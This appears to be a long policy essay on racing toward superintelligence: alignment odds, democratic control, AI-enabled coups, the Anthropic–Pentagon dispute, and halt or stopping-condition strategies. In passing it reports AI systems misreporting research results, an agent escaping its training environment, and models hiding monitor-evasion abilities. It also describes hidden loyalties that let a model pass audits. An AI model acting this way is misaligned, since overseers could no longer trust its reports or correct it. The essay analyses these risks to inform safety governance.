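Tegmark uses the word "hopium" to accuse supporters of a race of mistaking hope for evidence. The charge is unfair to some of their beliefs. Aschenbrenner calls his own plan terrible in some respects, and the evidence since 2024 supports his view that people can make somewhat capable models behave well most of the time. Optimists can also accuse the pessimists of overconfidence, since several of the pessimists' early predictions about how AI would develop were wrong.

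Someone who wants to build a system that nobody could correct needs good reason to think alignment will succeed, whereas a serious chance that alignment will fail is enough to justify waiting.

Evidence up to December 2026 suggests that people will probably be able to control models somewhat more capable than today's, provided they keep finding failures before they become serious. There is much less reason to expect the second stage to succeed by 2028 or 2030. Automated researchers have made real progress only on alignment problems with a clear score, and they have misreported their results even on those. Models are improving quickly, so that could change within a year, but the same improvement would bring the deadline closer.

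## Who would control a democratic superintelligence?

If researchers solve alignment in time, a superintelligence will reliably do what its controllers want. That makes the choice of controllers more dangerous, because rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse orders that obedient machines would carry out. In August 1991, Communist hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government and planned to have an elite KGB unit storm the Russian parliament building. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within three days.

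Aschenbrenner uses this reasoning to explain how a Chinese dictatorship could become permanent, but it applies just as well to an American president, general or chief executive.

### The case for government over a company

Aschenbrenner would rely on the institutions that already control the American military. In his chapter on The Project, he argues that society long ago decided that elected governments should command the armed forces, and he would apply the same rule to superintelligence. If a private company built it, he thinks the chief executive might be able to overthrow the US government. He compares private control to giving Elon Musk final command of the nuclear arsenal. He considers it radical to bet that the heads of AI companies will turn out to be benevolent dictators. He adds that the laboratories have so few internal controls that an unvetted employee could misuse the system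 unnoticed.

Aschenbrenner calls this a "Burkean" argument, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who trusted long-lived institutions more than newly designed ones. Elections, courts, the Constitution and a military chain of command have restrained American governments for more than two centuries. The AI companies' governance arrangements have a much shorter and worse record. OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but had to take him back within five days. Aschenbrenner also points out that the US military could already seize power, and that nobody tries to prevent this by giving several companies their own nuclear arsenals.

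This is a strong argument against leaving a superintelligence to company executives. It is less reassuring about the government, because one of the checks on Aschenbrenner's list is that generals refuse illegal orders. That check has worked while armies have been made up of people, and its record is little evidence that it would work with an army of machines. Courts have a similar weakness, since judges depend on officials to carry out their rulings.

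### Democratic checks on a fast, secret project

Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by the United States would be better than one led by China or Russia, as long as the United States remains a liberal democracy. They doubt that it would remain one, because the few people who ran a superintelligence would also have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. Those people might be a company's leaders, a project director or one part of the national security establishment, and democracy would depend on their goodwill.

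Katzke and Futerman argue that the system would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, so that it could refuse an illegal order as a soldier can. This is harder than ordinary alignment because someone has to decide which orders the system should refuse and who may change those rules. They think this would take political philosophy and ethics as well as engineering, and that a race would leave too little time and openness for the work. A project built quickly, in secret and without public input would also have a weak claim to represent democracy. Katzke and Futerman also suspect that no institution could limit so much power, in which case the best available outcome would be an enlightened despot.

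Aschenbrenner could answer that a secret project can still be accountable. He wants the Senate to confirm the project's senior officials, and he would not hide the program from Congress, as was done in wartime. Members with security clearances could question its leaders, as they now question the heads of the intelligence agencies. His answer to the problem of speed is weaker. Americans elect the House of Representatives every two years and a president every four. If an intelligence explosion fits ten years of progress into less than one, it could all happen between two elections.

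### Three routes to a coup

In April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published *AI-Enabled Coups* with the research group Forethought. The paper describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy.

In the simplest case, a head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him personally. He could do this gradually, and each step might have a respectable justification, for example that a commander in chief needs forces that follow orders without delay.

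The second route is hidden loyalty. A company executive, for example, could have a model trained to secretly serve him while behaving normally in every test. Because AI systems help to build their successors, each generation could pass the loyalty to the next until the armed forces adopted a model that had it. The "sleeper agent" experiments, in which hidden behavior survived safety training, suggest this is technically plausible.

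The third is exclusive access to the best systems. The leaders of the most advanced project could keep its newest models for themselves, perhaps citing security, and use them for strategy, hacking, persuasion and weapons design. Nobody else would have comparable help. The leaders also wouldn't need a large army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the military stayed out.

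Davidson and colleagues propose different safeguards for each route:

- Against open loyalty, developers and governments would adopt rules that AI systems must not assist a coup. The military would buy from several suppliers, and no single person could direct enough systems to seize power.
- Against hidden loyalty, independent teams would audit models, training data and code, and developers would secure their systems against tampering.
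- Against exclusive access, developers would share their strongest capabilities with several independent bodies and disclose what their models can do and how they use their computing power.

The rules on open loyalty are the easiest to write, but also the easiest for a president to change unless Congress has made them law. A model with a hidden loyalty may behave well in an audit because it recognizes the test, a problem developers already have with misaligned models. Sharing access is the simplest of the three to check, but it conflicts with Aschenbrenner's plan to lock down the laboratories.

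A coup could also bring back the danger of losing control of AI. A small group that seized power with AI would have to give its systems enormous authority, and it couldn't easily ask other people to supervise them. If the systems were misaligned after all, they would be well placed to take power themselves.

### One Western project or several

Davidson and colleagues advise governments to avoid a single centralized project if they can. Merging the laboratories is central to Aschenbrenner's plan. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines how a merger would affect racing, security and power, and tentatively concludes that it would probably do more harm than good, mainly by concentrating power.

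A merger would reduce racing among Western companies. The benefit might be modest, because regulation could also slow the companies down, and competition has some good effects on safety. For instance, companies examine one another's models and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western computing power could lengthen the American lead and allow a longer pause later. But a large bureaucracy might be slower and less inventive, and China might respond by merging its own laboratories or blockading Taiwan. A government that created the project to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, even with a longer lead.

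Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from, since it would have fewer systems to defend and more help from the US government. But it would also be a more tempting target, so foreign spies might attack earlier and with greater effort. If the project were larger than the companies it replaced, it could also have more staff and buildings to protect. Instead of creating a single project, the government could require every company to meet strict security standards.

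It is clearer that a single project would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell access to good models to survive, so other institutions and the public get capable AI too. A single project would not need to sell access. It would also work more closely with the White House, because a president can give one project far more attention than several. Rival companies also employ experts who could discover a hidden loyalty in another company's model and would have a motive to expose it. If four independent groups each had a 30% chance of discovering it, there would be a 76% chance that at least one would find it. The advantage would be smaller if all four used the same methods.

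A well-designed project could keep some of these benefits. One proposal would limit the project to pretraining models, which private companies would then adapt and compete to sell. Forethought objects that such limits are only policy, and that a project with enormous power could later ignore them.

Having several projects makes a plot more likely to be exposed, but it also makes an accident more likely. If each project had an independent 5% chance of building a misaligned superintelligence, four projects would have a 19% chance of building at least one. This gives people who think misalignment is the greater danger a reason to prefer a single project. People who expect alignment to succeed should worry more about who controls the superintelligence. Aschenbrenner is optimistic about alignment but still wants the projects to merge, so his case depends especially heavily on the checks inside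 the government.

### Amodei's warnings about democracies

Amodei shares some of this concern. In his January 2026 essay, he lists the misuse of AI to seize power as the third of five risks. He worries about autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, mass propaganda and AI that plans strategy for a government. He fears the Chinese Communist Party most, but he also names democracies with advanced AI and AI companies, including his own.

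He supports arming democracies with AI, but warns that because AI needs so few people to operate it, it could bypass the safeguards that normally keep democracies from turning their armies and intelligence services on the public. He adds that some democracies are already letting those safeguards erode.

Amodei would completely rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and he doubts that existing law is enough to prevent them. The US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the Constitution. Nobody could have listened to all the recordings until recently, but AI could transcribe them and work out the political loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment. Autonomous weapons are a harder case for him, since democracies may need them for defense. He mainly fears that too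 few people would have their "fingers on the button", and he suggests oversight from outside the executive branch.

All of these limits need someone with the authority to enforce them. In early 2026, Anthropic tried to enforce two of its own limits by contract.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers, but it still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts what followed, based on the court's opinion. On February 24, Hegseth told Amodei to accept such a term within three days. Anthropic refused on February 26, and on March 3 Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk. The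 Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. Its proposed terms would have kept a person in the "kill chain", the decisions leading to a lethal strike, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic-Pentagon Fight Raises AI Threat to Democracy’s Safeguard* (2026). According to Lawfare's summary, the government argued that building a company's private morality into its products as undisclosed restrictions could endanger soldiers and civilians.

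Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it due process, according to a CNN report quoted in CDR Salamander's *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (2026). Her ruling also stopped two broader measures: a ban on Anthropic that Trump had imposed across the federal government, and an order in which Hegseth forbade military contractors to deal with the company at all.

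On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority rejected the retaliation claim and accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

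On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request. Morse noted that the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

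Aschenbrenner's principle supports the Pentagon's claim to decide how the military fights, because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. But the principle does not justify punishing a company that declines to sell. Anthropic's lawyer argued in May that the government could stop buying Claude if it distrusted the model, and that Congress requires agencies to consider such milder measures first. The government's lawyer replied that the Pentagon had needed to act quickly, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

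The ruling also complicates the safeguards against coups. Katzke and Futerman want a superintelligence that refuses unconstitutional orders, while the majority treated a model's built-in limits as a possible military risk. "Any lawful use" would still allow a model to refuse an illegal order. But someone has to judge, often within minutes, whether an order is legal, and if the model isn't allowed to, that judgment is left to the people giving the orders.

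Lin ruled against the president, so the courts did act as a check, but they were slow. The appeals court had agreed to move quickly, yet it took 200 days to decide the case after Anthropic filed it. At the pace Aschenbrenner forecasts for an intelligence explosion, AI would make more than five years of ordinary progress in that time. The government would have replaced a model several times before a court ruled on how it may use that model.

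Congress could set limits in advance. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defense bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons by July, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include such limits in the bill for 2027, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. A law would meet the main objection to each side in the dispute, because elected representatives would set the limits instead of a company or a single official, and every supplier would have to follow them.

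### Better holders, lasting democracies and a share for allies

Supporters of a democratic lead make three independent claims: that superintelligence is safer under the control of democracies than of authoritarian states, that the winning country would remain a democracy, and that its allies would share control.

One objection to the first claim is that talking about "democracies" in general overlooks how particular governments have behaved. In 1942 the United States began interning about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them U.S. citizens. The Supreme Court accepted the policy's military justification two years later. In 1953 the American and British governments helped overthrow an elected prime minister in Iran. People elsewhere may reasonably ask why they should trust such governments with overwhelming power.

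Supporters can reply that the realistic alternative is worse. China has detained Uyghurs on a vast scale, and its citizens have no free press or independent courts through which to object. The United States eventually apologized for interning Japanese Americans and paid compensation to the survivors. This reply is good if one of the two countries is bound to build a superintelligence first, but weaker if they could agree that neither will.

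The United States apologized for interning Japanese Americans in 1988, 46 years after the internment began, and only because the survivors and their supporters could vote, sue and organize. Aschenbrenner prefers democracy because it can correct its mistakes. If the people in charge of a superintelligence could prevent such corrections, his reason for trusting democracies with it would no longer apply.

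The value of an American victory therefore depends on the second claim. Suppose the chance of a permanent dictatorship is 80% if China wins and 10% if the United States wins. An American victory would then reduce the danger by 70 percentage points. If building the system in a secret crash program raised the second figure to 40%, the reduction would be only 40 points. To keep the full benefit, an American government would have to put the safeguards in place before it had the system, while other people could still refuse to cooperate.

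Allies have even less assurance. Aschenbrenner's model for including them is the wartime Quebec Agreement with Britain, which did not last. In 1946 Congress passed a law that cut Britain off from American nuclear secrets, and most members did not know about the agreement. Britain had to build its own bomb and first tested it in 1952. If the United States built superintelligence first, its allies might not get the chance to build their own. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. People in allied countries would then be governed by a project they had not elected.

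A formal coalition could give allies more say. On Forethought's podcast, Hadshar discusses an "Intelsat model", which would treat AGI as shared commercial infrastructure. It is named after the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* contains a draft treaty in plain English.

The allies' power in such a coalition would depend heavily on its voting rules. If the United States held 55% of the votes and decisions needed a simple majority, the allies could advise it but never stop it. If decisions needed two-thirds, the United States would need the support of allies with about another 12% of the votes.

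A good voting rule would protect the allies only if the United States continued to obey it. The allies have bargaining power before the system exists, because the project needs Dutch chipmaking machines and Asian chip factories. They will have much less once the system exists and can design replacements for both. To keep a share of control, they would need some hold over the system itself, such as running part of it on their own territory or holding encryption keys it needs to operate.

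## How the strategies fare if alignment proves harder than expected

Allies can share control of a superintelligence only if someone can control it. Supporters of a democratic lead mostly assume that researchers will learn how with some extra months. But researchers might need decades, or never succeed, and a government that had organized its policy around winning would then have to change course very quickly.

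### Anthropic's three scenarios

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes three scenarios for how hard it will be to make advanced AI safe, and what the company would do in each. In the optimistic scenario, RLHF and Constitutional AI (training a model on a written list of principles) are already largely enough. The main dangers would then be misuse, mass automation and shifts in international power, and Anthropic said it might move its research toward such problems.

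In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is possible, but enough scientific and engineering work can prevent it. Anthropic promised to identify the risks and to find and share safe ways to train powerful models. At the easier end of this range, developers could get far by improving methods like Constitutional AI. Aschenbrenner's plan to muddle through fits this end. At the harder end, mechanistic interpretability might be developers' best hope.

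In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system broadly more intelligent than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic promised to collect evidence that this scenario holds and "sound the alarm", so that the world's institutions could prevent anyone from building such systems. In a slightly less pessimistic scenario, Anthropic might support halting AI progress while researchers kept working on safety.

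Developers may not be able to tell which scenario they are in. Anthropic warned that the worst cases might look like the optimistic one until very powerful systems existed, so it concluded that it should act as if it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. Someone at Anthropic wrote in an online discussion that even a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario would be "absolutely terrifying". In 2026, METR judged Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment in the company's existing models, so by its own rule Anthropic should still treat the pessimistic scenario as possible.

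In the published notes *Anthropic*, Matuschak found the 2023 statement unpersuasive because it did not discuss incentives. The company's founders, investors and employees would all have strong reasons to speed up. Sounding the alarm would also mean asking governments to ban the product Anthropic was founded to build.

### Four strategies compared

Governments could protect a lead held by private companies, as Amodei first proposed, or run a government project, as Aschenbrenner wants. They could also seek a lead but pass a law that forces developers to slow down when the evidence of safety is too weak. Or they could agree with their rivals to halt work on superintelligence until researchers have solved alignment.

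| Strategy | Optimistic scenario | Intermediate scenario | Pessimistic scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead held by private companies | Alignment succeeds, but companies may gain too much power | Succeeds only if competing companies slow down together | Some company builds a system nobody can control |
| Government project | Alignment succeeds, but a few officials may gain too much power | Succeeds if leaders order a pause and the lead outlasts it | Loss of control, unless leaders abandon the project |
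| Lead with a binding commitment to slow down | Alignment succeeds after a short delay | Succeeds if the lead is longer than the extra work | The leader stops, but a rival may carry on |
| International halt | Everyone waits for benefits they could have had safely | Gives researchers the most time, if it holds | Prevents loss of control for as long as it holds |

A lead usually shrinks gradually, and governments can see this in test scores and respond. But if someone builds a system that nobody can control, or one that obeys a single ruler, governments may never be able to correct the mistake. If alignment is hard, a private lead and a government project can both end in loss of control, because neither includes a rule for stopping. With a binding commitment to stop, the leading country's developers halt in time and its government can use what remains of the lead to negotiate, but after that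 the country's safety depends on the rival's caution.

An unnecessary halt would delay economic and medical progress by years. The loss would be permanent for people who died of curable diseases in that time, but governments could lift the halt whenever they chose. A halt could also end in a breakout. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, warns that countries would keep accumulating chips during the halt, so if they resumed racing, they might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power and move even faster than before.

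Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher compared four possible futures in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* and preferred "Off Switch and Halt", in which countries build the means to shut down dangerous AI development and then use them. According to *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, this strategy needs the fewest conditions to succeed. Needing fewer conditions is an advantage only if the conditions are about equally likely. If a halt needed one condition with a 10% chance, and a government project needed four independent conditions with a 70% chance each, the project would be more likely to succeed, at 24%.

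### A break-even example

A simple model shows how the choice between a lead and an agreement depends on the odds. It is an illustration, since nobody knows the real numbers. Let *p* be the chance that researchers solve alignment in time, and *h* the chance that an agreement holds until they do. If the agreement holds, the outcome is worth 1, and loss of control is worth 0. A world led by an aligned authoritarian AI is worth *a*. A democratic victory is worth *d*, which is less than 1 if the winners might abuse their power. The two choices are then worth:

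Seeking the lead: *pd*

Seeking an agreement: *h* + (1 − *h*)*ap*

The last term covers the collapse of the agreement. The model assumes that an authoritarian state then wins the race and has the same chance *p* of aligning its AI. Seeking the lead is better when:

*p* > *h* / (*d* − (1 − *h*)*a*)

If *a* is 0.2, the lead is the better choice when the chance of solving alignment in time exceeds these figures:

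| Chance the agreement holds (*h*) | No abuse of power (*d* = 1) | Some abuse of power (*d* = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 16% |
| 40% | 45% | 59% |
| 70% | 74% | 95% |

Two people can give the same odds of solving alignment and still disagree about whether to race for the lead. Someone who thinks an agreement has a 40% chance of holding would want at least a 45% chance of solving alignment before racing. Someone who gives the agreement a 10% chance would race at anything above 12%, accepting a risk of losing control as high as 88%. This is rational in the model because the agreement would probably collapse and leave a dictator to take the same risk.

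### What the example leaves out

The model treats *p* and *h* as independent, but harder alignment lowers both. An agreement that has to last 20 years is less likely to survive than one that has to last six months. Suppose there is a 20% chance of reaching an agreement, which is the top of the range that Kokotajlo and his colleagues give for their own plan. If it then has a 10% chance of collapsing each year, and the earlier formula for a seven-month lead supplies *p*, the results with *a* = 0.2 and *d* = 1 are:

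| Median extra time that alignment needs | *p* with a seven-month lead | *h* | The lead is better if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 56% | 19% | 23% |
| 3 years | 5% | 15% | 18% |
| 20 years | Under 0.1% | 2% | 3% |

If alignment takes about six months longer than the fastest schedule, seeking the lead is clearly better than seeking an agreement, even though an agreement would be safer if countries could reach one. If it takes three years, seeking an agreement is better despite its poor odds, because a seven-month lead is almost never long enough. As alignment gets harder, the chance that a short lead will be enough falls much faster than the chance that an agreement will survive.

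The model undervalues a failed agreement, since democracies might still win the race that followed. If they won half the time, the 45% threshold would rise to 63%. The model also omits the risk of war. A 10% chance that seeking the lead would cause a disastrous war would raise the threshold from 45% to 51%. However, waiting also has drawbacks. If the delay reduced the value of a successful agreement from 1 to 0.8, the threshold would fall from 45% to 36%.

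The formula fails altogether in the pessimistic scenario, where nobody can ever solve alignment. Both choices score zero because no agreement can hold until alignment is solved. But an agreement that held for 50 years would give people 50 years without a superintelligence, which is better than losing control at once.

Finally, governments in the model choose a strategy only once. In practice, a country could begin by seeking a lead and switch to an agreement if alignment proved hard, but only if it had prepared the means to stop and to check whether others had stopped too.

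### Deciding in advance when to stop

Developers can prepare by setting stopping conditions, which are results that would oblige them to halt. In November 2026 Amodei again rejected a pause, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He did not say what evidence would convince the company of this, so an outsider could not tell whether Anthropic had broken the promise.

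Anthropic describes something closer to a usable condition for changing plans on its Alignment Science Blog. Developers audit a model with several methods at once, and if they find signs of misalignment, they return to an earlier point in training and try again. If they keep failing in consistent ways, they change their plans and explain why alignment does not seem tractable.

Retrying is sensible when developers learn something from each failure, but it is dangerous in the pessimistic scenario. If every attempt produces a misaligned model and the audit has a 10% chance of missing the problem each time, the chance that at least one model passes is 27% after three attempts and 65% after ten. A good condition would therefore limit the number of attempts, name who must order the halt, and state what they would need to see before letting work resume.

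A law could make such conditions binding. In June, Amodei wrote that governments might need more aggressive rules if AI became more of a threat, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By November he was proposing legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and limits on the overall pace of frontier AI development.

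### Building the means to check and reverse

Countries would also need to set up ways to verify a halt before they wanted one, since doing so might take longer than a short lead lasts. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step toward verifying any promise to slow down, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. They would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, but evaluators at Anthropic cannot see what is happening in a Chinese laboratory.

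*AI 2040*, a plan by Kokotajlo and his colleagues for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, estimates that the first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data center. This is little for governments and companies already spending hundreds of billions on AI. Building the equipment would be worthwhile even if an agreement were unlikely, because without it, a government that learned alignment was harder than expected could only stop unilaterally.

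The plan also tries to make a broken agreement less dangerous. Each country would give its rival kill switches for its new data centers, or build the centers where the rival could destroy them without starting a war. The United States might build in Mongolia, and China in Canada. If the agreement collapsed, each country would destroy the other's new computing power, and both would return to roughly their earlier positions. But the arrangement would also let each country cripple the other's economy over an unrelated quarrel, so governments might find it harder to accept than the slowdown itself.

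Under *AI 2040*, countries would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems matched the best human experts, and use those systems for alignment research. If the research failed, the pause could continue indefinitely. Kokotajlo thinks three months would be far too short for this research, and even a decade would probably not be enough if humans did all of it. He expects about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if countries adopt the plan.

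### Plans for different levels of political will

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who also worked on *AI 2040*, has sketched what the world might do at different levels of political will. *The current bottleneck is political will not research*, an essay by the head of an AI policy think tank, describes the two extremes. Plan D is roughly today's world, in which perhaps ten people in each company are trying to implement safety measures. Under Plan A, countries slow down under a strong, enforced international agreement. Greenblatt tentatively estimated the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. He now expects a smaller difference.

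Even if the original figures were right, a world that prepared only for Plan A would remain in great danger. If Plan A had a 10% chance of happening and Plan D happened otherwise, the overall risk would be 41%. Safety measures that cut the risk under Plan D from 45% to 40% would help about as much as raising the chance of Plan A from 10% to 22%.

Some of those measures should be easy. SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices, gives the best company a score of 35% and estimates that a company would score 59% if it adopted every good practice already used in the industry. The alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris believes that about 40 measures, none of them very hard, would probably remove much of the problem, but he has become much less confident that companies will have the time or willingness to adopt them.

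Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, which he expects would slow China too, and then invite China to do the same. This is close to the strategy of a lead with a binding commitment, and it could begin without a treaty. Because solving alignment might still take longer than the lead lasts, the United States would have to start negotiating while it was ahead.

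### The proposal for shared limits

On November 30, 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed industry-wide stopping conditions in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control of its future.

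These limits would apply even in the optimistic scenario. Altman and Brockman warn that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

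Altman and Brockman suggest comparing models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which Pachocki had recommended a week earlier. A reader quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase thought this was much better than limiting computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using it more efficiently.

Kaplan replied on December 4. He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own pretraining loss, but argued that limits based on loss would miss what models learn in later training. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of overall ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

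Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. Honest companies might respond to the limit by relying more on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which they reward a model for good results. He considers this stage more likely to produce misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of sets of practice tasks for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

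He would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would close the loophole for reinforcement learning, but the last two are hard to measure. A model might hide its ability to evade monitors, and METR could not determine how much AI had accelerated research at Anthropic. Laboratories could begin with an imperfect measure if they set the limits cautiously. An outside body would still have to enforce those limits, especially on a company that was about to win.

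### Would a country that is winning stop?

Leading companies have briefly paused or delayed work on their models. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from its training environment, and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of its next model's training by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

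Anthropic made this decision while it was slightly ahead of its American competitors, so a leader can accept some delay. But the pauses lasted weeks, and Kokotajlo expects alignment to take more than a year. The reasons to continue are also growing. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public and describing a potential market of $30 trillion. A government would have less need to please investors, but it might believe that stopping would let a dictator dominate the world.

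A confident government would also need more evidence before it stopped. Suppose a government would abandon the race if it put the chance of solving alignment in time below 45%, and each warning sign is twice as likely if alignment is going to fail than if it is going to succeed. A government that starts out 60% confident would fall to 43% after one warning and should stop. One that starts out 90% confident would still be at 53% after three independent warnings, and would stop only after the fourth. In the pessimistic scenario, it might build something it could not switch off before it received four warnings.

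A long lead makes it easier to stop, but it also makes victory look more certain, and leaders who expect to win soon may see little reason to wait. A law passed before anyone is close to winning could let people outside the project, such as independent evaluators who answer to Congress, halt training. A president could still ask Congress to repeal the law, but would have to argue in public for going ahead without the required evidence of safety.
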